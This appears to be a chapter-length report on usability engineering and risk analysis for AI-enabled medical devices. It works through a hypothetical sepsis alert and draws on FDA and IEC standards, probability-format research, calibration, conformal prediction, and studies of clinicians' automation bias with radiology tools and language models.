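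A team's estimate of how often an imagined error will occur may be little better than a guess. Suppose the company's engineers assume that nurses will dismiss 1% of true alerts. Fewer than one of the 48 patients with true alerts would then go unexamined, and the team might drop the task from its final test. But if months of false alerts have led nurses to dismiss half of the true ones, 24 patients would go unexamined. The estimate of severity does not depend on how often nurses dismiss alerts, because late treatment of sepsis can kill in either case.

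Incident reports offer some support for putting severity first. Macquarie University's *AI-enabled medical devices raise safety concerns* describes an analysis of reported safety events, 82% of which involved problems with acquiring the data the AI needed. Among the events that harmed patients, however, human factors problems were proportionally more common than technical ones. A manufacturer that ranked problems purely by the number of reports would concentrate on data problems and could overlook errors that are more likely to injure someone. The figures are a poor guide to how often use errors happen, since a clinician who wrongly trusts an output may never realise there is anything to report.

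Ranking tasks by severity hardly helps the company decide which to work on first, because six of the seven tasks in the table are critical. Evidence about how often errors occur is more useful for this. If early tests show that nurses see nearly every alert but dismiss many of them, the company should work on reducing false alerts rather than making the sound louder. The final test should still include the task of noticing the alert. Critical tasks also push a device towards FDA's category 3, so a company that is allowed to argue from probability has a reason to underestimate them.

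### Ranking the controls

The FDA ranks controls in the same order as the IEC: safe design, protective measures, then information and training. A design change works even when the user is tired, whereas people forget their training over time and may not have written information within reach when they need it.

For the sepsis alert, removing the one-tap antibiotic order is safe design, because it takes away the quickest route from a false alert to a harmful treatment. Passing an unopened alert to a colleague is a protective measure, because it limits the harm if the nurse misses the alert. A training slide explaining that three in four alerts are false is information, and so is a sentence in the manual about women who have recently given birth.

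If participants make errors on critical tasks in the final test, the manufacturer cannot add a warning or more training and declare the risk reduced. FDA requires further test data showing that the change worked.

The ranking is harder to apply to an AI output than to a pump, where a designer can remove a decimal key, because no design can guarantee that a doctor will never believe a false alert. The strongest design control may be to raise the algorithm's specificity, which would reduce the number of false alerts. The screen would still need controls, since doctors might trust the remaining alerts more.

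FDA's examples of safe design include automating functions that are prone to use error when people perform them by hand. Automation can prevent arithmetic slips, but Strigini and Gadala warn that a very reliable alarm can lead users to depend on it completely. They may then miss dangers they would have caught without it. If a hospital introduces the sepsis alert to make up for nurses' lapses, nurses may watch less closely for the 12 patients it misses.

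Emergo by UL suggests showing confidence levels and requiring users to check the AI's work when its confidence falls below a set value. This requirement is a protective measure that works only if low confidence correlates with wrong outputs. It doesn't address errors that the model makes with high confidence. It also needs a way to confirm that the user has checked the patient, because a compulsory "I have checked" box shows only that the user tapped it.

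### Is accepting a wrong output a use error?

Suppose the alert for bed 12 is false. The nurse examines the patient and finds a fever and a fast pulse. The doctor reviews the findings and starts antibiotics. The patient, who has a viral infection, suffers a severe allergic reaction. The harm could result from a device failure, a use error or a clinical decision that the usability standard does not cover.

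This is hard to call a device failure, because the manufacturer's stated performance includes false alerts. That would change if the software had used another patient's readings, or if the true rate of false alerts were much higher than the stated rate.

Whether it is a use error depends on the definition. FDA's 2016 guidance defined a use error as an action that differed from what the manufacturer expected, had a result the user did not expect, and caused or could have caused harm. It excluded results caused solely by device failure. The doctor did not expect the reaction, but he and the nurse did what the manufacturer expected, so there was no use error. If he had treated the patient without any examination, that would have been a use error despite the false alert, because the alert would have been only part of the cause. The guidance recognises hazards that involve both use and device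 failure.

IEC's 2015 definition is broader. It covers an action that leads to a result other than the one the manufacturer intended *or* the user expected. Read literally, it could include the doctor's careful decision, since nobody intended or expected the patient to react badly. Almost every unlucky treatment would then count as a use error. The manufacturer can avoid this reading by clearly stating correct use in the specification, because it can then show that the doctor and nurse used the device as intended.

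The third possibility comes from the standard's 2007 edition, in which IEC excluded "clinical decision-making relating to the use of a medical device" from the scope. Interpreted broadly, the exclusion would cover any decision that a device informs, including a decision to treat because of a false alert. The most dangerous errors with diagnostic AI would then fall outside usability engineering. A narrower interpretation would exclude decisions such as whether a patient needs an infusion pump, but the standard would still cover how users read the pump's display.

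The 2015 edition replaced that text. It covers the risks of normal use, including use error, and its definition of use error makes no exception for actions that follow a clinical judgement. A manufacturer that wants to exclude such judgements therefore needs a basis in the current edition and cannot rely on the 2007 sentence alone.

The narrower interpretation also fits AI devices better. AHRQ describes clinicians moving from making decisions to reviewing AI outputs, which they accept, reject or revise as the "final filter". If a device is meant to have a clinician judge its output, that judgement is part of using the device. FDA already takes this view of the glucose meter, a much simpler device, by listing the decision about what to do next as the last task.

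The company could test whether a different interface would have changed the decision by showing some doctors the alert alone and others the alert with its probability and readings. If the second group treated fewer patients after false alerts, the original screen contributed to the error and the company should change it. If both groups treated the same patients, and independent specialists agreed that the examination findings justified treatment, the decision was clinical judgement. The risk of harm from a false alert would still belong in the ISO 14971 analysis, because the company can foresee it.

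### Gaps in the standards and two proposed answers

Strigini and Gadala reviewed the IEC 62366 usability standards and parts of IEC 60601, the series on the safety of electrical medical equipment. They think it plausible that these standards have reduced risks to patients. They mainly object that the standards give precise advice on easier matters, such as whether people can hear an alarm, but much vaguer advice on whether people will act on it.

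Strigini and Gadala note that IEC's alarm standard advises designers to minimise both false alarms and missed dangers, although for a given algorithm a threshold that reduces one usually increases the other. The hospital committee faced this trade-off when it gained six true alerts but also 141 more false ones. Strigini and Gadala also object that the standard defines an alarm condition as one in which the system has detected a danger, so a danger the system misses is not an alarm condition. An analyst who listed only alarm conditions would therefore leave out the error of taking the absence of an alert to mean "no sepsis".

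Strigini and Gadala's criticism of "abnormal use" has the widest consequences for AI. A nurse overwhelmed by false alarms may deliberately widen the alarm limits so that she can concentrate on her patients. The IEC standard suggests asking users after a test whether they understood the appropriate use and consciously acted against it. By that criterion, her choice looks like abnormal use, and the manufacturer would not have to assess its risk. Strigini and Gadala reply that the manufacturer could have prevented her choice by reducing false alarms, so it was not beyond reasonable control and belongs in the analysis.

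FDA's definition now raises the same question. According to Research Collective, a human factors consultancy, FDA's August 2026 revision replaced wording about violative or reckless use and sabotage with wording close to IEC's. The nurse's choice was deliberate, so its classification depends on whether the manufacturer could reasonably have done more through the interface. A company analysing the sepsis alert should treat habitual dismissal as a use error unless it can show that it has done what it reasonably can about false alerts.

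Strigini and Gadala based their critique on a close reading of the standards. They did not measure how designers apply them, and they call for research on this. They also worked from the text before the 2020 amendment. The amendment mentions stress and shift length, which helps a manufacturer describe a tired nurse but does not specify how many false alerts she should have to tolerate.

Industry has kept the existing process and added AI-specific considerations to it. *Usability Engineering for Medical Devices using Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2024) is a position paper by contributors from Siemens, Philips, Stryker, the Johner Institute and the design firm Benkana Interfaces. It identifies features of AI that can affect safe use, works through IEC 62366-1 with those features in mind, and offers a step-by-step guide to finding, evaluating and reducing the risks. IEC is taking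 the same approach in its planned Part 3, whose proposed scope is guidance on carrying out the existing process for AI devices. A manufacturer can therefore add AI errors to the analysis it already produces, as in the sepsis table, without building a separate system. But any weakness in the underlying definitions carries over unless the guidance addresses it.

Mathias and colleagues put more weight on what happens once the device is in use on the ward. Besides defining users, context and the division of tasks, they recommend outputs that are easy to understand and fit existing work, training where users need it, and safe fallbacks for when the system fails. They want manufacturers to watch for misuse and over-reliance after release, correct them, and tell users about changes to the system. Such monitoring addresses one of Strigini and Gadala's complaints, that a test of a single, often first-time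 use is unlikely to reveal habits that develop over months.

The Dresden team has not yet tried its seven recommendations in pilot projects, so nobody knows how much they reduce errors, but they can already improve an analysis. For example, the recommendation to provide fallback options adds recognising sepsis while the system is down, a task missing from the sepsis table. A possible use error in this task is that nurses who have relied on the alert for a year no longer look for the signs themselves. The company could test this by switching off the alert partway through a simulated shift.

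## Showing a probability so that users can interpret it

One row of the sepsis company's risk analysis describes a doctor who reads a 25% chance of sepsis as certainty. Surveys of clinicians suggest that this error is realistic, and experiments show that the presentation of the figure affects how often people make it.

### How well clinicians estimate probabilities

*Accuracy of Practitioner Estimates of Probability of Diagnosis Before and After Testing* (Morgan, Pineles and colleagues, 2021) reports a survey of primary care practitioners in the United States. Of the 723 invited, 553 answered every question. Most were doctors, and about half of the whole group were still in residency. They read four short cases and estimated the chance that the patient had the disease before a test, after a positive result and after a negative one. A panel of physicians worked out the correct ranges from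 the medical literature.

| Condition | Before the test: median estimate (evidence) | After a positive test: median estimate (evidence) |
|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 80% (25–42%) | 95% (46–65%) |
| Breast cancer | 5% (0.2–0.3%) | 50% (3–9%) |
| Cardiac ischaemia | 10% (1–4.4%) | 70% (2–11%) |
| Urinary tract infection | 20% (0–1%) | 80% (0–8.3%) |

The median estimate was too high in every case. The patient in the urinary case had foul-smelling urine but no pain or difficulty urinating, and 71% of the practitioners said they would prescribe antibiotics after a positive culture. The practitioners were responding to written cases and may act differently with real patients.

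Morgan and colleagues also looked at where the errors came from. They used each practitioner's estimates before and after a test to calculate the likelihood ratio the practitioner had implicitly applied. This ratio is the factor by which a test result multiplies the odds of disease (the chance of having it divided by the chance of not having it). The median for a positive urine culture was 9, the same as in the literature. The practitioners had judged the test well but had started from a 20% chance of disease for a patient whose real chance was at most 1%. For cardiac ischaemia, they misjudged both the starting chance and the exercise stress test, applying a ratio of 21 where the evidence supports 2 to 3.

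In one question that needed no medical knowledge, practitioners estimated the chance that someone with a positive test result had a disease. The disease affected 1 person in 1,000, and the test had a sensitivity of 100% and a specificity of 95%. The median answer was 95%. The correct answer is about 2%, because in every 1,000 people, the one who has the disease tests positive and so do about 50 who don't have it. Many practitioners may have repeated the specificity they had just read.

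The problem also occurs outside American clinics. *Family physicians overestimate diagnosis probabilities regardless of the test results* describes interviews with 414 family physicians in Istanbul, who overestimated the chance of disease in all six cases they were given.

If a sepsis screen shows only the system's sensitivity and specificity, clinicians have to estimate the starting probability themselves, which the practitioners in Morgan's study did badly. The company should do the calculation for them and show the result.

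### Natural frequencies

Natural frequencies are counts of people from a single group, such as "of 1,000 patients, 60 develop sepsis, and 48 of those 60 have an alert". Gigerenzer and Hoffrage (1995), in *How to Improve Bayesian Reasoning Without Instruction*, argued that people reason better with such counts than with percentages, because the counts leave less to calculate. They illustrate this with breast cancer screening. In percentages, the problem is as follows:

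- 1% of women in the age group have breast cancer.
- A woman with breast cancer has an 80% chance of a positive mammogram.
- A woman without it has a 9.6% chance of a positive mammogram.

To find the chance that a woman with a positive mammogram has cancer, the reader has to combine all three figures:

(0.01 × 0.80) ÷ (0.01 × 0.80 + 0.99 × 0.096) ≈ 7.8%

In natural frequencies, 10 of 1,000 women have cancer and 8 of those 10 test positive, as do 95 of the other 990. The reader needs only two counts:

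8 ÷ (8 + 95) ≈ 7.8%

The two calculations are mathematically equivalent, but the second has fewer steps and uses whole numbers. The 1% base rate needs no separate step because the counts already reflect it. In an earlier survey that Gigerenzer and Hoffrage cite, 95 of 100 physicians put the answer between 70% and 80%. In their own experiments, people without statistical training used correct reasoning for up to half of their answers when they were given frequencies.

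Natural frequencies also help medical professionals. *Natural frequencies improve Bayesian reasoning in simple and complex inference tasks* reports an experiment in which medical students solved four diagnostic problems. They averaged 7% correct with probabilities and 45% with natural frequencies, and on the easiest problem they went from 1% to 59%. Gigerenzer and Hoffrage (1999) studied physicians and found that 46% of their answers were correct with frequencies. Training can raise the figure further. *On the Supposed Evidence for Libertarian Paternalism* cites a study of 160 gynaecologists in which 21% could solve the mammogram problem at first and 87% could after learning to translate percentages into natural frequencies. A manufacturer should not rely too heavily on that result, because training ranks last among the risk controls.

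Pooled results show a more modest benefit from natural frequencies. *When, Why, and for Whom Are Natural Frequency Formats Most Effective* (McDowell and Jacobs, 2016) analysed 90 comparisons from 30 papers and confirmed that natural frequencies help, but the advantage shrank when both versions of a problem included a picture or gave the reader fewer figures to combine. *Why Can Only 24% Solve Bayesian Reasoning Problems in Natural Frequencies* (Weber, Binder and Krauss, 2018) reports that, in the published meta-analysis, 24% of people solved the problems with natural frequencies and 4% with probabilities. Weber and colleagues investigated why most people still failed with natural frequencies, and found that many participants converted them back into percentages and then got lost in the harder calculation.

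All these experiments asked people to calculate a probability, but a nurse who sees "about 25 of every 100 patients with this alert develop sepsis" only has to read one. The 24% success rate therefore does not mean that three-quarters of nurses would misunderstand that sentence. The findings apply more directly to the hospital committee, whose members have to calculate a probability from the sensitivity and specificity on the product's label and the rate of sepsis on their own wards.

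### The same alert on a ward with less sepsis

Suppose the hospital extends the alert to a short-stay ward where 20 of 1,000 patients develop sepsis instead of 60. Sensitivity is still 80% and specificity still 85%.

| | Original ward | Short-stay ward |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with sepsis | 60 | 20 |
| True alerts | 48 | 16 |
| False alerts | 141 | 147 |
| Positive predictive value | 25% | 10% |

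An alert multiplies the odds of sepsis by the same amount on both wards, 0.80 ÷ 0.15, or about 5.3, but patients on the short-stay ward start from lower odds. Nurses there see 163 alerts per 1,000 patients, not many fewer than the 189 on the original ward, and the alerts look the same. If the screen still shows "25 in 100", that figure is two and a half times the actual chance of sepsis.

This calculation assumes that sensitivity and specificity stay the same when the system moves, but they may not. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) examines version 2 of the Epic Sepsis Model, which hundreds of US hospitals use. The model scores each patient from 0 to 100. Across 227,091 hospital encounters at four health systems, the researchers found the score at which the model caught 60% of sepsis cases at each site,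 then compared the results.

| Health system | Sepsis among patients analysed | Score needed | Specificity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 4.1% | 14 | 83% | 13% |
| Oregon (OHSU) | 6.4% | 29 | 88% | 26% |
| Emory | 3.5% | 37 | 94% | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 1.8% | 35 | 96% | 20% |

The alert's positive predictive value was lower at Michigan than at MetroHealth because Michigan's specificity was much worse, although MetroHealth had the least sepsis, which alone would have given it the lowest value. At Michigan's specificity, only about 6% of MetroHealth's alerts would have been correct. Wong and colleagues suggest that the model performs worse on sepsis that begins during a hospital stay and on the complex patients at specialist centres. A manufacturer cannot correct for all this by adjusting the base rate in a formula, so each hospital has to measure the alert's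 performance on its own patients, and the screen needs a place to show the local figure.

The figure also depends on what the company counts. In the preprint *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026), Tuttle, Maas and colleagues tested the same Epic model without local tuning on 31,951 hospitalisations. When they counted each hospitalisation once, 14.5% of those the model flagged involved sepsis. When they counted each hourly prediction instead, about 4% of the positive ones were followed by sepsis within eight hours. Both figures are accurate, but the hourly one is closer to what a nurse experiences, since she responds to alerts as they arrive. A display should therefore state both the group and the period, as in "of 100 alerts like this one, about 4 are followed by sepsis within eight hours".

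### Calibration, and why a score may not be a probability

A model is well calibrated if its stated probabilities match observed frequencies. Of the patients it gives a 30% risk, about 30% should develop the disease. We can use the invented data in the table below to check whether the sepsis system's internal score, which runs from 0 to 100, can be read as a percentage. The system alerts for patients in the bottom two rows.

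| Average score | Patients | Developed sepsis | Observed frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 600 | 3 | 0.5% |
| 10 | 211 | 9 | 4% |
| 30 | 109 | 12 | 11% |
| 70 | 80 | 36 | 45% |

The score ranks patients sensibly, since sepsis becomes more common from each row to the next, but it is far too high as a probability. If the scores were percentages, about 122 of the 1,000 patients would develop sepsis, but only 60 do. A doctor who read "70" as a 70% chance would think sepsis much more likely than it is.

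The company can fix this by converting scores into observed frequencies, so that the screen shows 45% for a score of 70. The conversion holds only for similar patients. If the short-stay ward differed from the original only in having a third as much sepsis, a patient there with a score of 70 would have a risk of about 21%. Calibration alone is also not enough, because a model that gave every patient on the original ward a 6% risk would be perfectly calibrated but wouldn't help users tell which patients were more likely to have sepsis.

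Developers often summarise calibration in a single number, the expected calibration error. This is the average gap between the stated and observed figures in each group, weighted by the number of patients. For the table above, it is about 6 percentage points overall but about 22 points among the 189 patients with alerts. The overall figure is lower because it includes the 811 patients without alerts, whose scores clinicians never see. A manufacturer should therefore report the error separately for the outputs that users will see.

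Many scores look like probabilities but are not. Cresswell, Sui and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making*, note that modern neural networks do not automatically produce calibrated scores, even though the scores for the possible answers add up to one. Tuttle and colleagues describe the Epic model's score as a scale on which higher numbers mean higher risk, "although not an absolute probability". At the cut-offs that Wong and colleagues calculated, a patient with a score of 30 would have triggered an alert in Michigan and Oregon but not at Emory or MetroHealth. A company that shows such a score should at least leave off the percent sign, and should also check in formative tests whether nurses still read the number as a percentage.

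### Choosing a format

A designer can present the same estimate in several ways. The examples below are for the sepsis alert on the original ward.

| Format | Example | What it conveys | What it hides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage | "Risk of sepsis: 25%" | Small differences between patients | The group and period it refers to |
| Natural frequency | "Of 100 patients with this alert, about 25 develop sepsis" | The group, and the fact that most alerts are false | How this patient differs from the rest of the group |
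| Risk band | "High risk" | Whom to see first | The cut-off, and differences within the band |
| Colour | A red bar | Urgency, at a glance | The probability; whether red means likely or severe |
| Verbal label | "Sepsis likely" | A general impression in ordinary language | The number, which readers supply for themselves |
| Interval | "20–32%" | How precisely the data determine the estimate | Errors that have nothing to do with sample size |
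| Set of diagnoses | "Sepsis or viral infection" | Alternatives to consider | Which of them is more probable |

The label "likely" in this table is false, because only one in four patients with an alert develops sepsis. A writer at the company may have chosen the word because these patients have four times the average risk, but a doctor may reasonably take it to mean more than 50%.

Confidence intervals can give false reassurance. If 48 of 189 alerts are correct, the 95% confidence interval for the positive predictive value runs from about 20% to 32%. This interval reflects the uncertainty from having only 189 alerts. The positive predictive value on the short-stay ward is 10%, well outside the interval, and more data from the original ward would not reveal this.

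A natural frequency can also hide differences between patients. "About 25 of 100" is an average over everyone with an alert, but the calibration table shows that 109 of those patients have a risk of 11% and the other 80 have a risk of 45%. The band "high risk" would hide the same difference. The nurse would learn much more from a separate sentence for each group.

Pictures can help people who find numbers difficult. An editorial on a collection of studies, *Improving Bayesian Reasoning*, reports an experiment in which grids of natural frequencies helped medical patients with poor numerical skills the most. A grid for the sepsis alert might show 100 small figures with 25 shaded. It would suit a patient leaflet or a training session better than a phone screen at night.

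Experiments on natural frequencies mostly compare them with percentages, so they offer little guidance on bands, colours or intervals. A company that wants to use those formats should compare them in its own formative evaluation. It could show nurses the same ten patients in two formats, then ask whom they would see first and how many of the ten they expect to have sepsis. Nurses shown colours might prioritise patients well but estimate the number of sepsis cases poorly.

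FDA advises manufacturers, in draft guidance on AI-enabled devices, to choose a format that is clear and appropriate for each user and task, and to consider when extra information would make the output harder to understand. The sepsis risk analysis already gives the nurse, the doctor and the people who set the threshold different information. The nurse should see the probability as a natural frequency, beneath the instruction to examine the patient. The people who set the threshold should see the expected alert counts per 1,000 patients on each ward.

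### Sets of possible diagnoses

A system that distinguishes between several diagnoses can list all those it considers plausible. Such a list is called a prediction set. With a method known as conformal prediction, a developer can choose in advance how often the set should contain the right answer. Cresswell and colleagues state the guarantee as

P(the correct answer is in the set) ≥ 1 − α

where α is the error rate the developer is willing to accept, such as 10%. The standard procedure has four steps:

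1. Collect past cases with known answers that the developer did not use to train the model, say 99 of them.
2. For each case, subtract the model's score for the correct answer from 1. The result is large when the model gave the correct answer a low score.
3. Sort these numbers and take the 90th smallest of the 99. Suppose it is 0.8.
4. For a new patient, include every diagnosis for which 1 minus the score is below 0.8, which means every diagnosis with a score above 0.2.

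If the model gives a patient scores of 0.5 for sepsis, 0.3 for a viral infection and 0.1 each for dehydration and a drug reaction, the set is "sepsis or viral infection". For a patient with a score of 0.9 for sepsis, the set contains only sepsis. The set grows as the model becomes less certain, and the guarantee holds even if the raw scores are badly calibrated.

The guarantee requires new patients to resemble past ones, so the move to the short-stay ward could break it. It also applies only on average across all patients. Suppose the sets contain the right answer for 846 of 900 ordinary patients but for only 54 of 100 women who have recently given birth. The overall rate is 90%, but the sets for these women are wrong almost half the time. The guarantee is weaker still for a yes-or-no question about a rare disease. On the original ward, a system that always answered "no sepsis" would be right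 for more than 90% of patients but miss every case. Developers can calibrate each group separately if they have enough cases in each.

Cresswell and colleagues tested whether conformal sets help people. In a preregistered randomised trial, 450 paid volunteers classified photographs of objects, the emotions in online comments, or names in sentences. Some had no help, some always saw the model's top three answers, and others saw conformal sets of varying size. The researchers matched the two kinds of set so that they contained the correct answer equally often. In all three tasks, people were moderately more accurate with conformal sets than with the fixed list of three. In the emotion task, accuracy was 59% with conformal sets and 55% with the fixed list. Conformal sets did not consistently make people faster.

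The benefit came largely from cases where the model was confident and the set contained a single answer. When the researchers made the sets for the emotion task larger on average, accuracy fell to 57%. People also did worse on types of object that the model recognised poorly, where the sets could make them less accurate than they were unaided. In two of the three tasks, the model's single best answer was right more often than people who had the sets were.

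The trial does not settle what a hospital should display. No participant saw the obvious alternative, a single answer with a calibrated probability, and the volunteers were members of the public doing tasks that required only fluent English. Doctors have knowledge that the model lacks, which could make a list of alternatives more useful to them, but the list could also just take longer to read without helping.

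A set also doesn't show how likely each option is. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) argues that the best way to use a set is underdefined. For example, "sepsis or viral infection" could mean that sepsis has a 90% chance or a 30% chance, and the doctor needs to know which in order to weigh the danger of delay against the harm of unnecessary antibiotics. Calibrated probabilities would at least make that calculation possible. A short list with a probability beside each diagnosis would be a sensible design to test.

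### Uncertainty in the words of a language model

Some products use a large language model, an AI system that generates text, to write summaries or answer questions. The user gets sentences such as "this is probably early sepsis" and has to infer the model's confidence from the wording.

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) measured how well people can judge whether a language model's answer is correct. The researchers gave 301 adults in the United States 40 questions each, with answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 or GPT-4o. Some questions were multiple-choice on academic subjects and the others were trivia. Participants read the model's answer, usually with an explanation, and estimated the chance that it was correct. They could not see the model's confidence, which the researchers calculated from the probabilities it had assigned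 internally to the possible answers.

The readers' estimates were much less well calibrated than the models' internal confidence. On the multiple-choice questions, readers mostly erred by trusting the answers too much. Readers were also poor at telling right answers from wrong ones. Steyvers and colleagues measured this as the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer received a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing would score 50%. The models' internal confidence scored 75% to 78%, and the readers scored about 59% to 60%. The internal confidence therefore contained useful information about the models' reliability that their ordinary prose did not convey.

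In a second experiment, the researchers had the models open with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure", and varied the length of the answer. Readers were more confident in an answer when the opening phrase expressed more certainty. They also trusted longer answers more, although the extra text did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. When the researchers kept only the responses whose wording matched the model's internal confidence, readers were better at doing this and their estimates were better calibrated.

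That last result comes from a simulation, because no participant used a system that matched its wording to its confidence throughout. The wording also did not make participants' own answers to the multiple-choice questions more accurate. They could tell that an answer was doubtful but did not know enough to replace it. A nurse who reads "I am not sure" can do more, because she can examine the patient. The researchers also chose questions across the whole range of model confidence, and the models got only 50% to 63% of them right, so people used to better performance would naturally overestimate the models' accuracy.

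The three models are now old, and newer ones may phrase their answers differently, but overconfidence persists. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Moore, 2026), a preregistered study of recent models, found that their confidence exceeded their accuracy on average. The models were most overconfident on hard tasks and underconfident on the easiest ones. Matching the wording to the model's confidence would therefore pass the error on to the reader, including in hard cases, where a clinician is most likely to want help.

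A manufacturer should therefore not let the language model choose how to express certainty. It can calibrate the estimate on cases like those the users will see, check the difficult ones separately, and then insert a fixed phrase with its number, such as "sepsis is possible: about 25 in 100 patients like this develop it". The same risk should have the same phrase in every summary. Otherwise, a nurse who reads "possible" on Monday and "cannot be excluded" on Tuesday may wonder whether the risk has changed.

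## Helping users accept correct advice and reject wrong advice

A nurse who knows that about 25 in 100 sepsis alerts are correct can still make the wrong decision about a particular patient. She has to act on true alerts and recognize false ones. An overall accuracy figure does not show whether she does both, so a manufacturer needs to record what users decide before and after they see the advice.

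### Measuring reliance

Suppose the sepsis company asks 20 doctors to judge 20 recorded cases each, for a total of 400 decisions. For each case, the doctor states whether the patient is developing sepsis, sees whether the system gave an alert, and then confirms or changes the answer. The company knows the true diagnoses and chose the cases so that the output is right in 300 decisions and wrong in 100. The wrong outputs are seeded errors, which testers include on purpose to see whether users catch them. The results below are invented.

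| System's output | Doctor's first answer | Decisions | Right at the end | Wrong at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 220 | 220 | 0 |
| Right | Wrong | 80 | 60 | 20 |
| Wrong | Right | 70 | 42 | 28 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 30 | 0 | 30 |

Reliance shows only where the doctor and the system disagreed at first:

over-reliance rate = correct first answers given up after wrong advice ÷ all correct first answers that met wrong advice = 28 ÷ 70 = 40%

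under-reliance rate = wrong first answers kept despite right advice ÷ all wrong first answers that met right advice = 20 ÷ 80 = 25%

Accuracy rose from 72.5% (290 correct answers) to 80.5% (322). The company could truthfully report that improvement without mentioning that doctors gave up two in five of their correct answers when the advice was wrong.

*The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a study of radiology residents, uses a simpler count, treating any final answer that matched a wrong suggestion as automation bias. By that rule, the sepsis doctors would show automation bias in 58 of 100 decisions. But they had reached 30 of those wrong answers on their own, so the rule counts lack of skill as misplaced trust.

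Recording a first answer may itself make doctors less likely to follow the advice, since people who have committed to a view tend to defend it. The company can check this by showing a second group the output straight away and a third group no output. If the second group is right in 35% of the cases where the advice is wrong, and the third group is right in 70% of the same cases, the wrong advice has lowered accuracy by 35 percentage points.

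Whether a product helps overall also depends on how often its advice is wrong. In the table, right advice added 60 correct answers per 300 outputs and wrong advice removed 28 per 100:

change in accuracy = 0.20 × share of right outputs − 0.28 × share of wrong outputs

Accuracy rises by 8 points when 25% of the outputs are wrong, but it would fall by 4 points if 50% were wrong, even if the doctors relied on the advice in the same way. Researchers often include far more errors than a working product would make, because they need enough to study. Their experiments are therefore better evidence about over-reliance than about a product's net effect.

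### Experiments with radiologists

In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms, each with a suggested category on BI-RADS, the standard scale for breast images. The first ten suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly after a right suggestion | Rated correctly after a wrong suggestion |
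|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience reduced the effect but did not remove it. Every mammogram came with a suggestion, so the gap between the columns combines the help from right suggestions with the harm from wrong ones. If inexperienced readers would have scored 60% unaided, wrong suggestions lowered their score by 40 points, not the full 60-point gap. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, notes that the AI system was simulated, so the experiment shows how radiologists responded to advice they believed came from an AI product, at an error rate the researchers chose.

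A later eye-tracking study suggests that wrong advice does harm by leading people to examine the evidence less closely. According to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, median sensitivity fell from 71% to 39% when the AI wrongly indicated that a mammogram showed no cancer. Radiologists looked at the cancers less often and for less time, and in many cases they sided with the AI after barely examining the evidence. The equivalent error with the sepsis alert is to skip a patient's bedside because no alert has appeared.

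False positives may affect experts less than inexperienced users. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers each assessed 20 brain scans with and without AI. On scans where the AI marked an aneurysm that was not there, inexperienced readers called 63% of cases unremarkable without AI and 23% with it. Very experienced readers called 63% unremarkable both with and without AI. Each percentage is based on only 30 readings, so the study does not establish that false positives have no effect on experts.

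*When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments from many fields. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than the better of the human or the AI working alone. The shortfall was small (0.23 standard deviations) and concentrated in tasks that required choosing between options. The combination tended to outperform both when people were better than the AI at the task, and to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. A likely reason is that someone who knows more than the AI can recognise its mistakes, while someone who knows less may overrule it when it is right.

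That analysis covered experiments published up to mid-2023, but the pattern has continued with newer systems. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises three randomised trials of doctors using language models, the latest from 2026. Assistance improved performance in two of the trials, but doctors using a model did not reliably outperform the model alone in any of the three. Such a product can still be useful, because the patient would otherwise have an unaided doctor, but its manufacturer cannot assume that adding a doctor will filter out the model's errors.

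### Doctors who receive faulty advice from a language model

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial in Pakistan with 44 doctors who had all completed 20 hours of AI training, including how to evaluate a model's output critically. Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half of the doctors received error-free recommendations, while the other half received recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases.

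Blinded assessors scored the doctors' diagnostic reasoning. The group with error-free advice averaged 84.9% and the group with faulty advice averaged 73.3%, an adjusted difference of 14 points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The faulty advice contained errors in only half of the cases, so the drop in score on those cases may have been about twice as large. Consulting the advice was optional, and NEJM Clinician reports that about 70% of participants in both groups did so.

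The trial had no group without advice, so the 14-point difference between good and faulty advice does not show that the doctors would have done better with none. A separate trial, *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, compared 60 trained doctors with and without access to a language model, and those with access scored 27.5 points higher. This gives doctors a good reason to consult such models, which makes it harder to justify simply telling them to be more sceptical.

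Only one of the recent studies recorded answers before and after advice and reported both kinds of reliance. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) built CORA, a system that searches guidelines, textbooks and case reports and then answers dermatology questions with citations. Forty-six doctors answered 16 questions each, saw CORA's answers and sources, and could then change their own answers, which gave 736 paired decisions.

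The doctors' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, as they corrected 110 wrong answers and turned 23 correct answers into wrong ones. When the doctor was right at first and CORA was wrong, the doctor gave up the correct answer in 17 of 48 cases (35% over-reliance). When the doctor was wrong at first and CORA was right, the doctor kept the wrong answer in 61 of 171 cases (36% under-reliance). In the other six changes from correct to wrong, CORA had agreed with the doctor's first answer, so these were not over-reliance.

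Chanda and colleagues' counts also imply that CORA alone was right in 644 of the 736 decisions, or 87.5%. The doctors improved a great deal but were still less accurate than the system advising them, as Vaccaro and colleagues' results would predict. Simply telling them to trust CORA less would have widened that gap.

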